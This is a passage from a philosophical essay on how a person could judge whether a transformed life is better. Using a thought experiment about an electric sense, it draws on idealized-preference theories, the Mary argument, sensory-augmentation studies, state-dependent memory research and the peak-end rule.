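Muehlhauser and Williamson weaken Sobel's objections by distinguishing a definition of what is good for a person, which has to give the right answer every time, from a method of finding out, which can make mistakes. If Ana's good is defined as whatever she prefers once her memories return, then a distorted memory would make the wrong life good for her, which is absurd. If her preference is only evidence of what is good for her, the distortion makes that evidence weaker, but we can still use it, though we may want other evidence as well.

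Campbell makes the task easier by asking only which life is more satisfying to live. His imaginary judge can replay any life as often as she likes, forgetting the others each time, and compare the lives in pairs. Because she forgets, repetition can't make her bored or bitter, which was another of Loeb's worries. Campbell concedes that nobody can feel a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it at the same moment, but he argues that nobody can fully taste chocolate and strawberry at once either, and people compare those without difficulty. He therefore rejects "inflated demands of accuracy".

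He also shows how a judge can rank lives when she is unsure about some of them. A life gets two points each time it wins a comparison, one point for a tie and none for a loss. Suppose that the AI also offered Ana a life on a research ship. She can't decide between the settlement and the ship, or between the ship and home, but she is certain that the settlement was more satisfying than home. The scores would be:

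- settlement: 1 + 2 = 3
- ship: 1 + 1 = 2
- home: 0 + 1 = 1

The scores rank the three lives even though two of the three comparisons were ties. However, the number of comparisons grows quickly, because *n* lives need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them. The thirty-one ice cream flavours in Campbell's example would need 465.

Campbell expects different judges to agree, because each of them would have had exactly the same experiences. If so, the problem of too many voices disappears. But he gets this agreement by setting aside most of what people disagree about. He admits that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and that most people would not want that life even if they knew it would satisfy them most. Ana has to say which life is better, and for that she needs her values as well as her memory of how the days felt.

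Sobel later softened his own objection. According to Bramble's review of Sobel's 2016 essay collection, *From Valuing to Value*, Sobel suggests in a postscript to the paper that one mind might not have to hold all the lives at once. It could be enough to compare some of them in pairs. Or each life could get its own score, based on how far it satisfied the preferences the person had while living it. A life that satisfied 74% of them would score 74, and nobody would need to compare it with any other life.

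Bramble is still as pessimistic as Sobel was in 1994, and doubts that a person's preferences about her life can be well informed if she knows little about the other lives she might have led. Ana's case supports him. If the settlement gradually taught her to want only what it could provide, she would score close to 100, as would Sidgwick's contented pig. The separate scores avoid the difficulty of comparing lives by omitting the comparison, which the trial is supposed to provide.

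Sometimes neither life may be better than the other. Railton accepts that several different lives could be equally good for a person. Two lives may also be good in such different ways that neither is better, yet they are not exactly equal. One sign of this is that a small improvement to one of them doesn't settle the choice. Suppose that Ana cannot choose between home and the settlement, and then learns that her house in the settlement would be slightly nicer than she had expected. If the two lives had been exactly equal, the nicer house should decide it, so if she still can't choose, they were not. "I can't say" could therefore be an accurate verdict, but it would not support the AI's claim that the settlement was better.

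### Copies that live different lives

If one person can't live both lives without each affecting the other, perhaps two people who started out the same could each live one. Muehlhauser and Williamson arrived at this idea through a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should be guided by people's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. To apply this to humanity, an AI might first have to work out what each person would want, which raises Sobel's problem again.

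Muehlhauser and Williamson adapt Bostrom's suggestion of making decisions with a parliament. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting at different points in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would sit in the parliament, where they would vote on what she should do and trade with one another. A copy of Ana who had lived in the settlement might care most about keeping the electric sense, while a copy who had stayed at home might care most about the marriage and not object to the sense. They could agree that Ana should have the sense and live with her husband, which neither of them had tried.

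No member of this parliament has to forget a life and suddenly recall it, so the objections about recollection and sanity do not arise. Voting also lets the many voices reach a decision. Muehlhauser and Williamson conclude that the parliament avoids three of Sobel's four objections, but they think the "better off dead" objection may still apply. A copy who had lived a magnificent life could still vote with contempt for Ana's current life.

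The problem of too many voices may also be harder to escape than they suggest, because someone has to decide who sits in the parliament. Suppose the AI makes some copies of Ana as she was at twenty-two and others as she is today, and that 80% of the younger copies and 30% of the older ones favour the settlement. With ten seats for each group, the settlement wins by eleven votes to nine. If the older group has twenty seats and the younger group still has ten, it loses by sixteen to fourteen, even though the level of support within each group is the same. Muehlhauser and Williamson also warn that if most of the lives open to a person would drive her mad, choosing members at random could let mad versions of her decide the vote.

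They also concede that no member will have lived all the lives. If people can judge some lives only by living them, every copy votes partly in ignorance and may overvalue or undervalue what it knows. Copies also don't start without earlier experience. A copy of Ana made today remembers more than forty years at home, so in the settlement she is a serial participant who never returns, like Paul's vampires, while her counterpart at home has never been to the settlement.

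Someone could try to fix this by giving one Ana the memories of all the copies, but she would then face the sudden recollection that the copies were meant to avoid.

Even without a parliament, the copies could be very good witnesses. Ana found other people's reports hard to use because she did not know which of their traits affected how they felt about the sense. A recent copy would share nearly all her traits, including the ones nobody had thought to measure. If the copy came to love the settlement, Ana could be fairly confident that she would too, though this would not show that she would be right to love it. Nobody can copy a person yet, and a simulation accurate enough to be a reliable witness might be someone with interests of her own, perhaps including an interest in not being switched off afterwards.

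### Which Ana should have authority

Each design produces at least one Ana who knows more than she does now, and these Anas may disagree. Choosing the Ana who knows most may not settle the disagreement, because there may be more than one. Campbell reports an objection to Brandt from J. David Velleman, who points out that a human being could know everything only if we changed her mind a great deal. There may be many ways to do that, and they could leave her with different desires. Railton hoped to reach the fully informed person through a series of small changes in belief, each with a predictable effect on what she wants. He admitted that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which he called a big "if". Two equally knowledgeable copies of Ana might want different things for her if one came to know the settlement through a close friend and the other through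 a quarrel.

Ana could choose a judge by her current standards. She might trust a version of herself who has rested, talked things over with her sister and is not in love with anybody in the settlement. But she may be unsure about these standards too, and they could be wrong. If they led her to choose a version of herself who cared nothing for her husband, she might reasonably decide the standards were wrong and keep the marriage.

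Ana also can't let the judge decide whether the judge has authority. An Ana improved by the settlement would approve of the process that changed her, but so would a brainwashed Ana. Her approval would come from values the process had produced, so it gives us almost no evidence about whether the process was good.

Ana should probably treat these possible selves as advisors and decide for herself how far to trust each one. She could reasonably trust a version less the harder it is to follow. If a copy tells her that the choir no longer matters, for reasons that only someone with the electric sense could understand, Ana doesn't have to give up the choir. But she should still take the copy seriously, because even a copy who was right might not be able to explain it any better. At some point there may be nothing more to discover about which version is correct, and she will have to decide which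 one she wants to become.

Before the trial, she should write down whose verdict will count and what would make her distrust it. If she waits until the end, whichever self is present then will be tempted to choose her own verdict. Writing it down beforehand also fits Sidgwick's view that the question is what she would want now. She can still change the rule later, but she would have to explain why, and her doctors could compare her explanation with what she wrote.

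People can check the AI's claim by running more than one kind of trial and seeing whether they lead to the same verdict. It then matters less which version of a person is the best judge. In a serial trial, where Ana lives one life after another, novelty may make the settlement seem better than it is. Novelty should matter much less for an Ana who remembers no other life. If Ana prefers the settlement in both trials, novelty is probably not the reason.

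| Design | What it keeps | What it loses | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial: Ana lives in the settlement and then at home, remembering both | Her memory is continuous, and she can compare the lives as she goes | Neither life is fresh, because each colours the other, and everyone in the settlement knows she will leave | The returned self, from back in her old life |
| Amnesia: Ana lives each life without remembering the other, then recovers both sets of memories | She experiences each life without comparing it with the other and without waiting for it to end | She may not be able to feel again what she now remembers, her friendships may rest on a deception, and the shock may harm her | Ana after her memories return, who is not quite the person who lived either life |
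| Copies: one Ana lives in the settlement while another lives at home | Neither life interrupts the other, each can go on for years, and the witnesses are as much like Ana as possible | Nobody has lived all the lives, and the result may depend on which copies take part | The baseline self after hearing their reports, or the copies themselves by voting and bargaining |

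## What the participant still knows after the return

In both the serial and the amnesia trial, Ana no longer has the electric sense when she compares the two lives, so she has to rely on whatever she kept from when she had it. Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about what a person learns from a new experience, mostly by discussing an imaginary scientist called Mary. A short sequel to her story raises the question of what a person keeps once the experience is over.

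### Mary goes back into the room

*What Mary Didn't Know* (Jackson, 1986) describes Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television lectures, she has learned every physical fact about the world, including how colour vision works. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used the case to argue against physicalism, the thesis that the world is entirely physical, because Mary knew all the physical facts and still had something to learn. Many philosophers reject his conclusion, but in a survey described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, 82% of respondents accepted the argument's first step, that Mary would not know what it is like to see red while she was still in the room.

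Suppose Mary has to go back after ninety days. Her eyes still work, so she could see red again if someone brought her a tomato. Ana is worse off because her doctors have removed the sense itself. The encyclopedia mentions a variant closer to Ana's case, in which Mary has seen only in black and white since birth and doctors then give her colour vision. If they later reversed the operation, she couldn't see red even when looking at a tomato.

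### Whether Mary learned a fact or gained an ability

Lewis thought that Mary gains a set of abilities. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he lists the abilities to recognise an experience, to imagine it, and to predict one's own behaviour by imagining it. For example, someone who has tasted Vegemite can easily predict whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), he lists the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. *The Ability Hypothesis*, by Zakeri and Ghasemi, quotes a passage in which Lewis says his opponents confused two senses of "knowledge", knowing how to do something and knowing that something is so.

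He compared us to a machine with two parts. One is a data bank, which stores what people tell the machine and draws conclusions from that information. The other makes a template of each pattern it encounters and uses the template to recognize that pattern later. No matter how full the description in its data bank, the machine may be unable to make a template for a pattern it has never encountered. Mary's first tomato gives her a template for red. If the second operation destroyed that template, she might still have the entry "saw red, loved it" in her data bank, but she would be no better at imagining red than she was before she left the room.

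Jackson agrees that Mary gains abilities but doubts that they are all she gains. In his example, she once heard a lecture on whether we can know what goes on in other minds. After seeing the tomato, she thinks she has learned what other people experience when they look at tomatoes. Then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising from a single case. Her abilities have stayed the same throughout, so she must be wondering whether she has learned a fact about other people. Jackson admits that this is not a proof. Lewis may not need to resist the argument strongly, since the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Lewis never claimed Mary learned only abilities.

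Jackson's worry applies to Ana as well, because the AI's claim is about how people in general would live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant of the Mary case by the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin, about a woman called Marianna. Marianna sees red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but no sky and no bananas. She now knows the colours, but she can't tell which of four coloured slides matches the sky as other people see it. Ana could likewise learn exactly how a neighbour's field feels to her and still be wrong about how it feels to anyone else.

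The dispute about what Mary learned makes less difference to what she can keep. Suppose she learned the fact that seeing red is like *this*. While she looks at the tomato, "this" refers to her experience. Back in the room it refers to nothing, unless she can imagine the colour. Grzankowski and Tye, in *What Acquaintance Teaches*, hold that Mary's new knowledge is factual but has to be connected in the right way to her acquaintance with red. This leaves open how the connection lasts. Cath (2024), in *Knowing what it is like and the three "Rs"*, answers that keeping the knowledge depends at least partly on keeping Lewis's abilities, whichever theory of the original lesson is right. Even Earl Conee, who thinks that Mary becomes directly acquainted with red and that this acquaintance is not an ability, can accept that she needs the abilities to go on knowing red afterwards.

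On day eighty-nine, Ana can know what the sense is like just by paying attention to it, even if she has a very poor imagination, but a week later she can no longer do this.

### Four things that could outlast the sense

In a trial that aims at restoration except for memory, Ana is supposed to return to how she was before but keep her memories. But she could keep some kinds of memory and lose others, and some of what she learned may not be memory in the ordinary sense.

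Facts about what happened are the easiest to remember. The philosopher Barbara Montero, whom Cath quotes, remembers that labour pains hurt but can't remember what they felt like. Ana could likewise remember that her electric sense grew stronger near water, that she slept badly for the first week and that she cried on day eighty when she thought about leaving. She doesn't need the sense to remember these facts, and she can write them down in case she forgets. But anyone who reads her notes can learn them too. Cath observes that a person can know and remember that Vegemite is salty and rather like soy sauce without ever having tasted it.

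Episodic memory is memory of particular events, which a person seems to partly relive. Such a memory can survive with part of it missing. Someone who ate Vegemite years ago may still picture the dark spread on the knife and the lightly toasted bread, but be unable to bring back the taste. Conversely, Montero can imagine the sound of a Chopin prelude without remembering the recital she gave when she was ten. Ana will probably remember sitting by the lake with a friend, because she saw and heard most of that evening with senses she still has. It is less certain that she can remember how her friend's field felt.

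That depends on the third thing, the ability to imagine the experience again. Cath insists the imagining must be accurate. He invents an American called Eric whose Australian friends have misled him about Vegemite, so that he imagines a sweet spread tasting of liquorice. Eric would discover his mistake at the first bite, but Ana could slowly come to imagine the sense wrongly and have no way to notice, since she can't compare what she imagines with the real thing.

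Removing a sense organ doesn't necessarily destroy this ability. Beethoven went on composing after he lost his hearing, so he could evidently still imagine music, though he had heard for decades and Ana would have had her new sense for only three months. Lewis allowed that someone could know what Vegemite tastes like without eating it, if she had artificially produced traces of the experience. If he was right, the knowledge depends on the traces, not on a working tongue. Ana might therefore still be able to imagine the sense if doctors removed only her electric organ, but she would probably lose that ability if they also undid every change in her brain.

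Practical skills are more mixed, because some can't be used without the sense. Ana may have learned to tell from across a dark room that a neighbour is upset. She can't do this without the sense, though she might retain the skill, as a pianist does without a piano, and use it again if the sense came back. Other skills could still work. If she first noticed through the sense that her neighbour falls silent before he loses his temper, she can watch for the silence with her ordinary senses. Her doctors could test such skills, but the results wouldn't help much in deciding whether the life was better.

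Lewis's list also includes recognition, which can survive when imagination fails. Cath gives the example of a television theme tune that a person hasn't heard for decades and can't bring to mind, but would know instantly if she heard it. He thinks that in some contexts we would say she still knows what it is like to hear the tune. Montero, however, thinks that people who can recognise a pain when it returns, but can't call it up in between, don't know what it is like in between. Cath suspects that no single ability settles the question in every context, and that people judge these cases differently depending on which ability they have in mind.

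Imagination matters most for Ana's purposes, because she can use it at will to think about whether she wants the experience again. She can recognise the electric sense only if somebody gives it back to her. Her doctors could restore it for an hour, some months after her return, to find out whether it seemed familiar. This might also revive some of what she had forgotten, since people sometimes remember things better in the state in which they learned them.

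### A colour that no screen can show

In 2025 a few people saw a colour that probably no one had seen before, in a trial much smaller than Ana's settlement. The human retina has three types of colour-sensitive cone cell, called L, M and S after the long, medium and short wavelengths of light they respond to. Any ordinary light that stimulates M cones also stimulates L or S cones, so the brain never receives a signal from M cones alone. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to produce that signal. They mapped one to two thousand cones in each participant's retina, tracked the eye's movements in real time, and aimed about a hundred thousand tiny laser pulses per second at chosen cells. They called the resulting colour "olo".

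The five participants were aged 30 to 57. Three were coauthors of the paper, but they did not know which condition they were seeing in each trial. Each participant looked at a fixed point and saw the colour slightly to one side, in a square less than twice as wide as the full moon. This square alternated with a second one, whose colour the participant adjusted until the two looked the same. The five made 222 matches this way. In one series they compared olo with light of nearly a single wavelength, which gives the purest blue-greens ordinary vision allows. They had to add white light to olo before it would match, so olo lay outside the normal range of colours. Participants described it as "teal" or "green, a little blue", and consistently rated its saturation four out of four, compared with an average of 2.9 for the nearest single-wavelength colours.

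When the researchers deliberately aimed the pulses two cells away from their targets, the participants' matches shifted back towards the laser's ordinary colour. This is good evidence that the novelty came from the targeting and not from the participants' expectations. Even with correct aim, the participants saw only an approximation of pure olo, because the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the light the cones captured went to neighbours of the intended cell.

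Participants could not see olo outside the sessions, because no paint or screen can produce it. They matched, named and rated the colour while looking at it, so the results establish that they saw something new, but not whether they could picture it the following week. A follow-up could test this fairly easily by showing participants several versions of olo, diluted with different amounts of white, and asking which one they had seen before. People who had only read a description would take the same test. If they did just as well, the participants would seem to have kept little from the experience beyond what the description contained.

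Even if participants did much better than the readers, Ana might not. Someone who has forgotten olo, an extreme blue-green, can start from a vivid teal and imagine something stronger, as Kind recommends, but Ana has no weaker version of an electric sense to start from.

### A belt that shows the way north

The feelSpace belt gave people a new kind of information for weeks rather than seconds. Peter König and his colleagues at the University of Osnabrück fitted a belt with a compass and a ring of vibrating elements, so that the wearer always felt a vibration on the side of the waist facing north. *Beyond sensory substitution* (Nagel, Carl and colleagues, 2005) introduced the project, which was meant to test the idea that the quality of a sense depends on learning how its signals change as we act. If it does, an adult might acquire a new way of perceiving through the skin she already has.

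One early wearer was Udo Wächter, a system administrator at the university who wore the belt for six weeks in 2004. He told a journalist that he suddenly had a kind of map of the city in his head and could always find his way home. He also felt the vibration moving around his waist in his dreams.

*Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (König, Schumann and colleagues, 2016) describes a larger study. Nine people aged 19 to 32 wore the belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks, while five others went without one. Both groups spent about an hour and a half a day walking, cycling or otherwise navigating outdoors. The researchers recorded participants' brain activity during sleep on four nights and scanned their brains before the training and in its last week. They also used questionnaires, interviews and a homing task in which participants had to return to their starting point.

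Belt wearers had more REM sleep on the first night of training than before it, which fits the idea that they were learning a skill. Brain scans suggested changes in regions that deal with sensation, movement and navigation. The wearers also said they perceived space differently and felt more confident in finding their way. However, the belt did not significantly improve their performance on the homing task. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a real improvement, but the result also suggests that people's confidence in an ability may change more than the ability itself.

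In an earlier analysis of the wearers' accounts, published in 2014, Kai Kaspar and colleagues found that eight of nine wearers reported a new sense of spatial perception, while none of the people without belts did. The wearers described a greater awareness of where things were in relation to themselves and to one another, and many felt that their mental map had grown. They did not say that they could feel the Earth's magnetic field. According to *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations of the Blind*, sighted wearers had a strong feeling that they would never get lost again.

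The last measurements in the seven-week study came in the final week of training, before the participants gave up their belts. A later paper, *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, has better evidence that the belt helps people learn their surroundings. People who had trained with it for six weeks learned more about the layout of a virtual town. But they wore the belt for every task except pointing north, so most of this improvement shows what people can do with the extra sense rather than what they keep without it.

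Most of what is known about taking the belt off comes from remarks the first wearers made to the same journalist. Wächter felt lost, sometimes felt a phantom buzzing, and bought a satellite navigation device, which he checked obsessively. One woman was so dizzy and disoriented for two days that her colleagues wanted to send her home from work. König, who had also worn the belt, said that his living space "shrank quickly" and that the world seemed smaller and more chaotic.

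These wearers clearly remembered that things had been different, and they missed it. Their reports don't show that they could still imagine the difference. Feeling a phantom buzz is not the same as having the wider sense of space, since anybody can imagine a vibration at the waist. Some things they learned could easily have lasted, such as Wächter's discovery of how much the roads wind. It would have been useful to ask them a few months later how a familiar walk had seemed with the belt on, and to compare their answers with what they said at the time.

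### Remembering only that it was wonderful

Suppose that two months after her return, Ana is sure the electric sense was wonderful but can no longer imagine it. She remembers her judgment but not the experience that led to it. She may now seem no better off than someone who has heard from a stranger that the sense is wonderful.

She is better off than that in at least one way. A woman who remembers that her first labour was agony, but can't recall the pain itself, has a good reason to ask for an epidural the second time. Her reason is better than one based on a friend's story, because she knows how labour affected her. Moss's doubt about whether other people's reports would apply to Ana does not arise with Ana's own report. Ana also knows roughly what she means by "wonderful", whereas a stranger might use the word for something much milder.

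Ana's memory of the trial has less value if the settlement changed what she cares about. She would then be relying on the judgment of someone she was during the trial, with different tastes, which is closer to relying on another person.

Ana also can't use the memory to answer new questions. If her husband fell ill, she might wonder whether the settlement's silent evenings would comfort her if he died. Lewis's Vegemite taster can work out whether she wants more by imagining the taste, but Ana can't imagine the evenings, so she can say only that "it was wonderful." A stranger who still lives in the settlement could tell her what the evenings were like for someone who was grieving, and that testimony would probably be better evidence on this question than her own memory.

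Ana's sister gains less from the memory than Ana does. When Cath recommends a New Zealand ice cream he hasn't eaten for years, he draws on his knowledge of how it tastes, but Ana could tell her sister only what she had concluded at the time. Her sister would be hearing one more person's testimony, and the reports of fifty other returned participants would count for more.

If Ana keeps only the conclusion, a diary could preserve it just as well, and the entry wouldn't change as she got older. But a diary full of "wonderful" would not help her much with the verdict, because she would be comparing a single word with a Thursday evening at choir that she can imagine in detail, down to the cold hall and the tea afterwards. She should write down comparisons during the trial, while she has the sense and still remembers the choir well, such as whether she would have given up that evening by the lake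 for a good rehearsal, and why.

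## How memory can misreport the trial

Even the memories that Ana keeps may mislead her. She gives her verdict at home, without the electric sense, so her old life may be easier to remember than the trial. She also has to sum up ninety days in one judgment, and people who do this tend to rely heavily on a few moments. Psychologists have studied both problems, but mostly with word lists, alcohol and short bouts of pain, so applying their results to a way of living takes some care.

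### Remembering better in the same state

In state-dependent recall, people remember something better when they are in the bodily or mental state in which they learned it. The standard experiment has two states, A and B. Each participant learns something in one of them and later tries to recall it, either in the same state or in the other one, which makes four groups. Suppose that A is being sober, B is being drunk, and everyone learns a list of words. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

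| | Recall sober | Recall drunk |
|---|---|---|
| Learned sober | 12 words | 8 words |
| Learned drunk | 7 words | 9 words |

People who were drunk both times recalled fewer words than people who were sober both times, because alcohol is bad for memory in general. But they recalled more than people who learned the list drunk and then sobered up. To measure the effect of being in the same state both times, researchers compare the two matched groups, which average 10.5 words, with the two mismatched groups, which average 7.5. Each pair contains one group that learned drunk and one that recalled drunk, so the three-word difference can't come simply from alcohol making people worse at learning or recalling.

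At home, Ana is in the same state she was in during her old life, but not the state she was in at the settlement. If her recall depends on her state, she will remember the settlement less well than her old life. On day eighty-nine, when she had an electric sense, she would instead have had more trouble remembering the choir.

### Drinkers and divers

In *Alcohol and recall* (1969), Goodwin, Powell and colleagues gave four memory tasks to male volunteers who were either sober or drunk, then tested them twenty-four hours later in the same state or the other one. On tasks that measured recall, men who had been drunk the first time did better if they were drunk again. On a recognition task, changing state made no significant difference.

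Later results with alcohol are less consistent. In *Individual differences in state-dependent retrieval effects of alcohol intoxication* (1986), Kent, Gunn and colleagues tested twelve people repeatedly and found that some showed the effect three times as often as others. It was more frequent in people with a history of blackouts and heavy drinking. Many stories also describe drinkers who hide money or a bottle while drunk and can find it only when drunk again. *What Happened*, a 2003 review of alcohol and memory, mentions these stories but concludes that clear evidence for the effect is lacking.

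The best-known experiment of this kind tested places rather than drugs. In 1975 Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley had divers listen to lists of words on land or underwater and recall them four minutes later in the same place or the other one. Each diver did all four combinations, and the divers recalled much more when the places matched. Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, notes that virtually every textbook he has used in thirty years of teaching describes this result. He estimates the effect at 2.7 standard deviations or more. Studies of remembering in a matching place often find about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would put the average person in the matching place ahead of only about 60% of the people in the other one.

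Murre repeated Godden and Baddeley's experiment with sixteen divers and found no advantage to recalling words in the place where they were learned. Divers who had learned words underwater recalled more of them on land than underwater. Murre's milder conditions might explain some of this. Godden and Baddeley's divers went down seven metres in cold open water off Scotland over four days, whereas Murre's finished in about an hour and a half in a heated pool 1.8 metres deep, while a television crew filmed them. A corrected analysis in Murre's 2022 addendum found a statistically significant interaction between the place of learning and the place of recall, but the pattern still differed from Godden and Baddeley's.

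By 1980 there was a fairly good explanation for many of the conflicting results with drugs. State dependence appeared mostly when people had to recall things without reminders. When experimenters gave them a definite cue, such as the category a forgotten word belonged to, the effect nearly always disappeared. *Amphetamine Fails to Alter Cued Recollection of Emotional Images*, a 2014 paper, fits this pattern. Researchers randomly assigned people to take amphetamine or a placebo before learning and again before recall. They expected people to remember more when the two states matched, but the drug made no difference to what people recollected with cues.

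So Ana's memory is more likely to be wrong if her sister asks what the settlement was like than if she asks what happened on the night the generator failed.

Ana may also find some memories harder to recall than others. In *Context-dependent memory effects in two immersive virtual reality environments* (Shin, Masís-Obando and colleagues, 2020), people studied items in a virtual ocean or on a virtual Mars, each with its own background knowledge. They recalled items better in the environment where they had studied them, and the advantage was larger for items that had seemed relevant to that environment. If the same holds for Ana, then away from the settlement she will remember its meals more easily than the things that made sense only there, which matter most to her verdict.

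### What happens in the brain

Experiments on mice suggest how a memory could become tied to a state. The drug gaboxadol acts on some of the receptors for GABA, a chemical that quiets nerve cells. Researchers injected gaboxadol into the mice's hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering events, and taught them to fear a particular place. According to *Benzodiazepine-induced anterograde amnesia*, a review of sedatives and memory, the fear they learned was state-dependent, meaning they needed the drug again to show it fully. In 2015, Vladimir Jovasevic and colleagues linked this effect to miR-33, a small RNA molecule. *microRNA-33 maintains adaptive thermogenesis via enhanced sympathetic nerve activity* reports that miR-33 affects state-dependent memory by regulating several GABA-related genes in the hippocampus.

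Other drugs damage memory in a different way. Mice given the sedative lorazepam before training did badly on a similar test whether or not they received it again before the test. They probably never stored the memory properly, in which case they couldn't have recalled it in any state.

There is less evidence about the mechanism in people. *State-dependent memory mechanisms insights from neural circuits and clinical implications*, a review from October 2025, reports that a closer match between a person's emotional states at learning and recall is associated with more similar brain activity patterns and more accurate recall. Another review, *Post Traumatic Stress Disorder and Substance Use Disorder*, describes the memory loss as usually moderate but occasionally complete.

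Nobody knows whether an electric sense would change Ana's state as thoroughly as a drug does. Gaboxadol changes how nerve cells respond to one another, while a new sense might mainly give them something new to respond to. If so, coming home may affect her memory much as surfacing affects a diver's, and the loss could be small. But besides removing the sense, the doctors undo whatever other changes they can, and each of those could have been part of the state in which she formed her memories.

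### Doing science inside an altered state

If people understand something only in a certain state, one response is to study it in that state. The psychologist Charles Tart proposed this when about half of American college students had tried marijuana. Researchers had told the students that its main effects were a slightly faster heartbeat, red eyes and some trouble with memory, and Tart asked who would risk prison for that. He thought scientists were missing what mattered to the people who took it. In one of his examples, a man on LSD tells an investigator that they are one and have no separate selves. The investigator records a confused sense of identity, and the man concludes that the investigator can't see the obvious.

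Tart (1972), in *States of Consciousness and State-Specific Sciences*, therefore proposed that trained researchers enter an altered state together. Once they agreed that they had all reached the same state, they would make observations, build theories and test one another's predictions without leaving it. Tart added in a note that a scientist back in his ordinary state might find his own work hard to understand, because too little of it would carry over, even though it would make perfect sense when he returned to the altered state. Ana is in roughly this position when she reads her diary at the kitchen table.

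One objection is that nobody outside the state can check the findings. Tart replied that physics is not much different, because he couldn't confirm a physicist's observations without years of training to become a credible observer. He also warned outsiders against assuming that people in another state are talking nonsense. Someone who knows no Polish might think two friends had become incoherent when they had only started mixing Polish into their English.

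The comparison with physics is weaker than Tart suggests. People who can't follow physics can still see that a radio works, and a physicist can learn the subject without giving up her ordinary judgment. Tart himself noted that in many altered states people feel they are perceiving the truth directly and lose interest in checking it, and that one person's illusion can spread to others in the same state, so that they seem to confirm each other. He proposed to guard against this by insisting on predictions that experience could test. This would expose an illusion that came and went at random, but not one that everyone reliably shared. For example, if a drug makes everything seem profound, people who have taken it can correctly predict that the next remark will seem profound.

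Outsiders can still check some claims. Tart pointed out that people in one state can sometimes observe directly what people in another can only theorise about. If Ana's neighbours say they can feel that a man is upset before he shows it, a visitor could record their guesses and compare them with what the man says later. The visitor could not run a similar test of their claim that their life is better.

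More recent writers have tried to involve more people in the checking. *Towards psychedelic apprenticeship*, for example, recommends that people test their psychedelic insights in a wider community. FindCenter's *Future Psychenauts with Charles T. Tart*, a description of a later interview with Tart, says that the ambition behind his own proposal has not been realised.

Tart thought that a scientist who could enter either of two states could judge whether a theory from one of them made sense on its own terms. Ana is nearly such a person, but she is never in both states at once, so she always has to remember one of the lives she is comparing.

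### How people sum up an episode

Even if Ana can recall the settlement quite well, she still has to turn many remembered days into one judgment. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past episode largely by its most intense moment and its last one. A related finding, called duration neglect, is that the episode's length has little effect on their judgment.

A simple peak-end score is the average of the peak and the end. Imagine that Ana rated her life out of ten at five points during the trial, and that it went in one of these two ways:

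| | Ratings | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | (7 + 7) / 2 = 7 |
| Uneven | 4, 4, 10, 4, 9 | 31 / 5 = 6.2 | (10 + 9) / 2 = 9.5 |

Ana would have felt better on average in the steady version, but if she remembers each version by its peak and its end, she will think the uneven one was much better. Longer dull stretches would not change her mind, since five more ratings of 4 in the middle of the uneven version would lower its average to 5.1 but leave its peak-end score at 9.5.

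In an early experiment, Carol Varey and Daniel Kahneman showed people series of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. People judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, even though the second series just adds five more minutes of discomfort to the first.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tried the same thing with real pain. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for sixty seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for thirty more seconds while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C, which most of them still found unpleasant, but less so. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, twenty-two chose the longer one. Most students knew that it had lasted longer, but they hardly used this knowledge in choosing.

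The students' discomfort ratings help explain the result. Of the twenty-one whose discomfort clearly dropped as the water warmed, seventeen chose the longer trial. The other eleven felt little or no improvement and split almost evenly between the two trials.

Medical patients show a similar pattern. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found that how much pain people remembered from a colonoscopy was strongly related to the pain at the worst moment and in the last three minutes, while long procedures were not remembered as especially bad. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than the earlier part of the procedure, so these patients rated their pain in the final minutes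 at 1.7 out of ten, compared with 2.5 in the other group. They also remembered the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 compared with 4.9.

Half a point is a modest difference. An error of that size could reverse Ana's verdict only if home and the settlement are close in quality.

### How far the rule reaches

The peak-end rule also explains less of what people remember than they sometimes assume. In the colonoscopy trial, remembered pain had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with peak pain, 0.33 with pain at the end and only 0.10 with duration. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later judgments, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation in those judgments unexplained. The overall average predicted the judgments about as well, and duration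 had essentially no effect.

The average may do so well because in most episodes it rises and falls with the peak and the end. It differs from them when an episode is uneven, which is when memory seems least accurate. Gavaruzzi, Lotto and Rumiati (2010), in *Recalling pain experienced during a colonoscopy*, found that the variation in a patient's pain helped to predict the gap between the pain she recalled and her actual average, and that her expectations beforehand mattered too. A first stay in a strange settlement with a new sense is likely to be uneven, and Ana will arrive with strong expectations.

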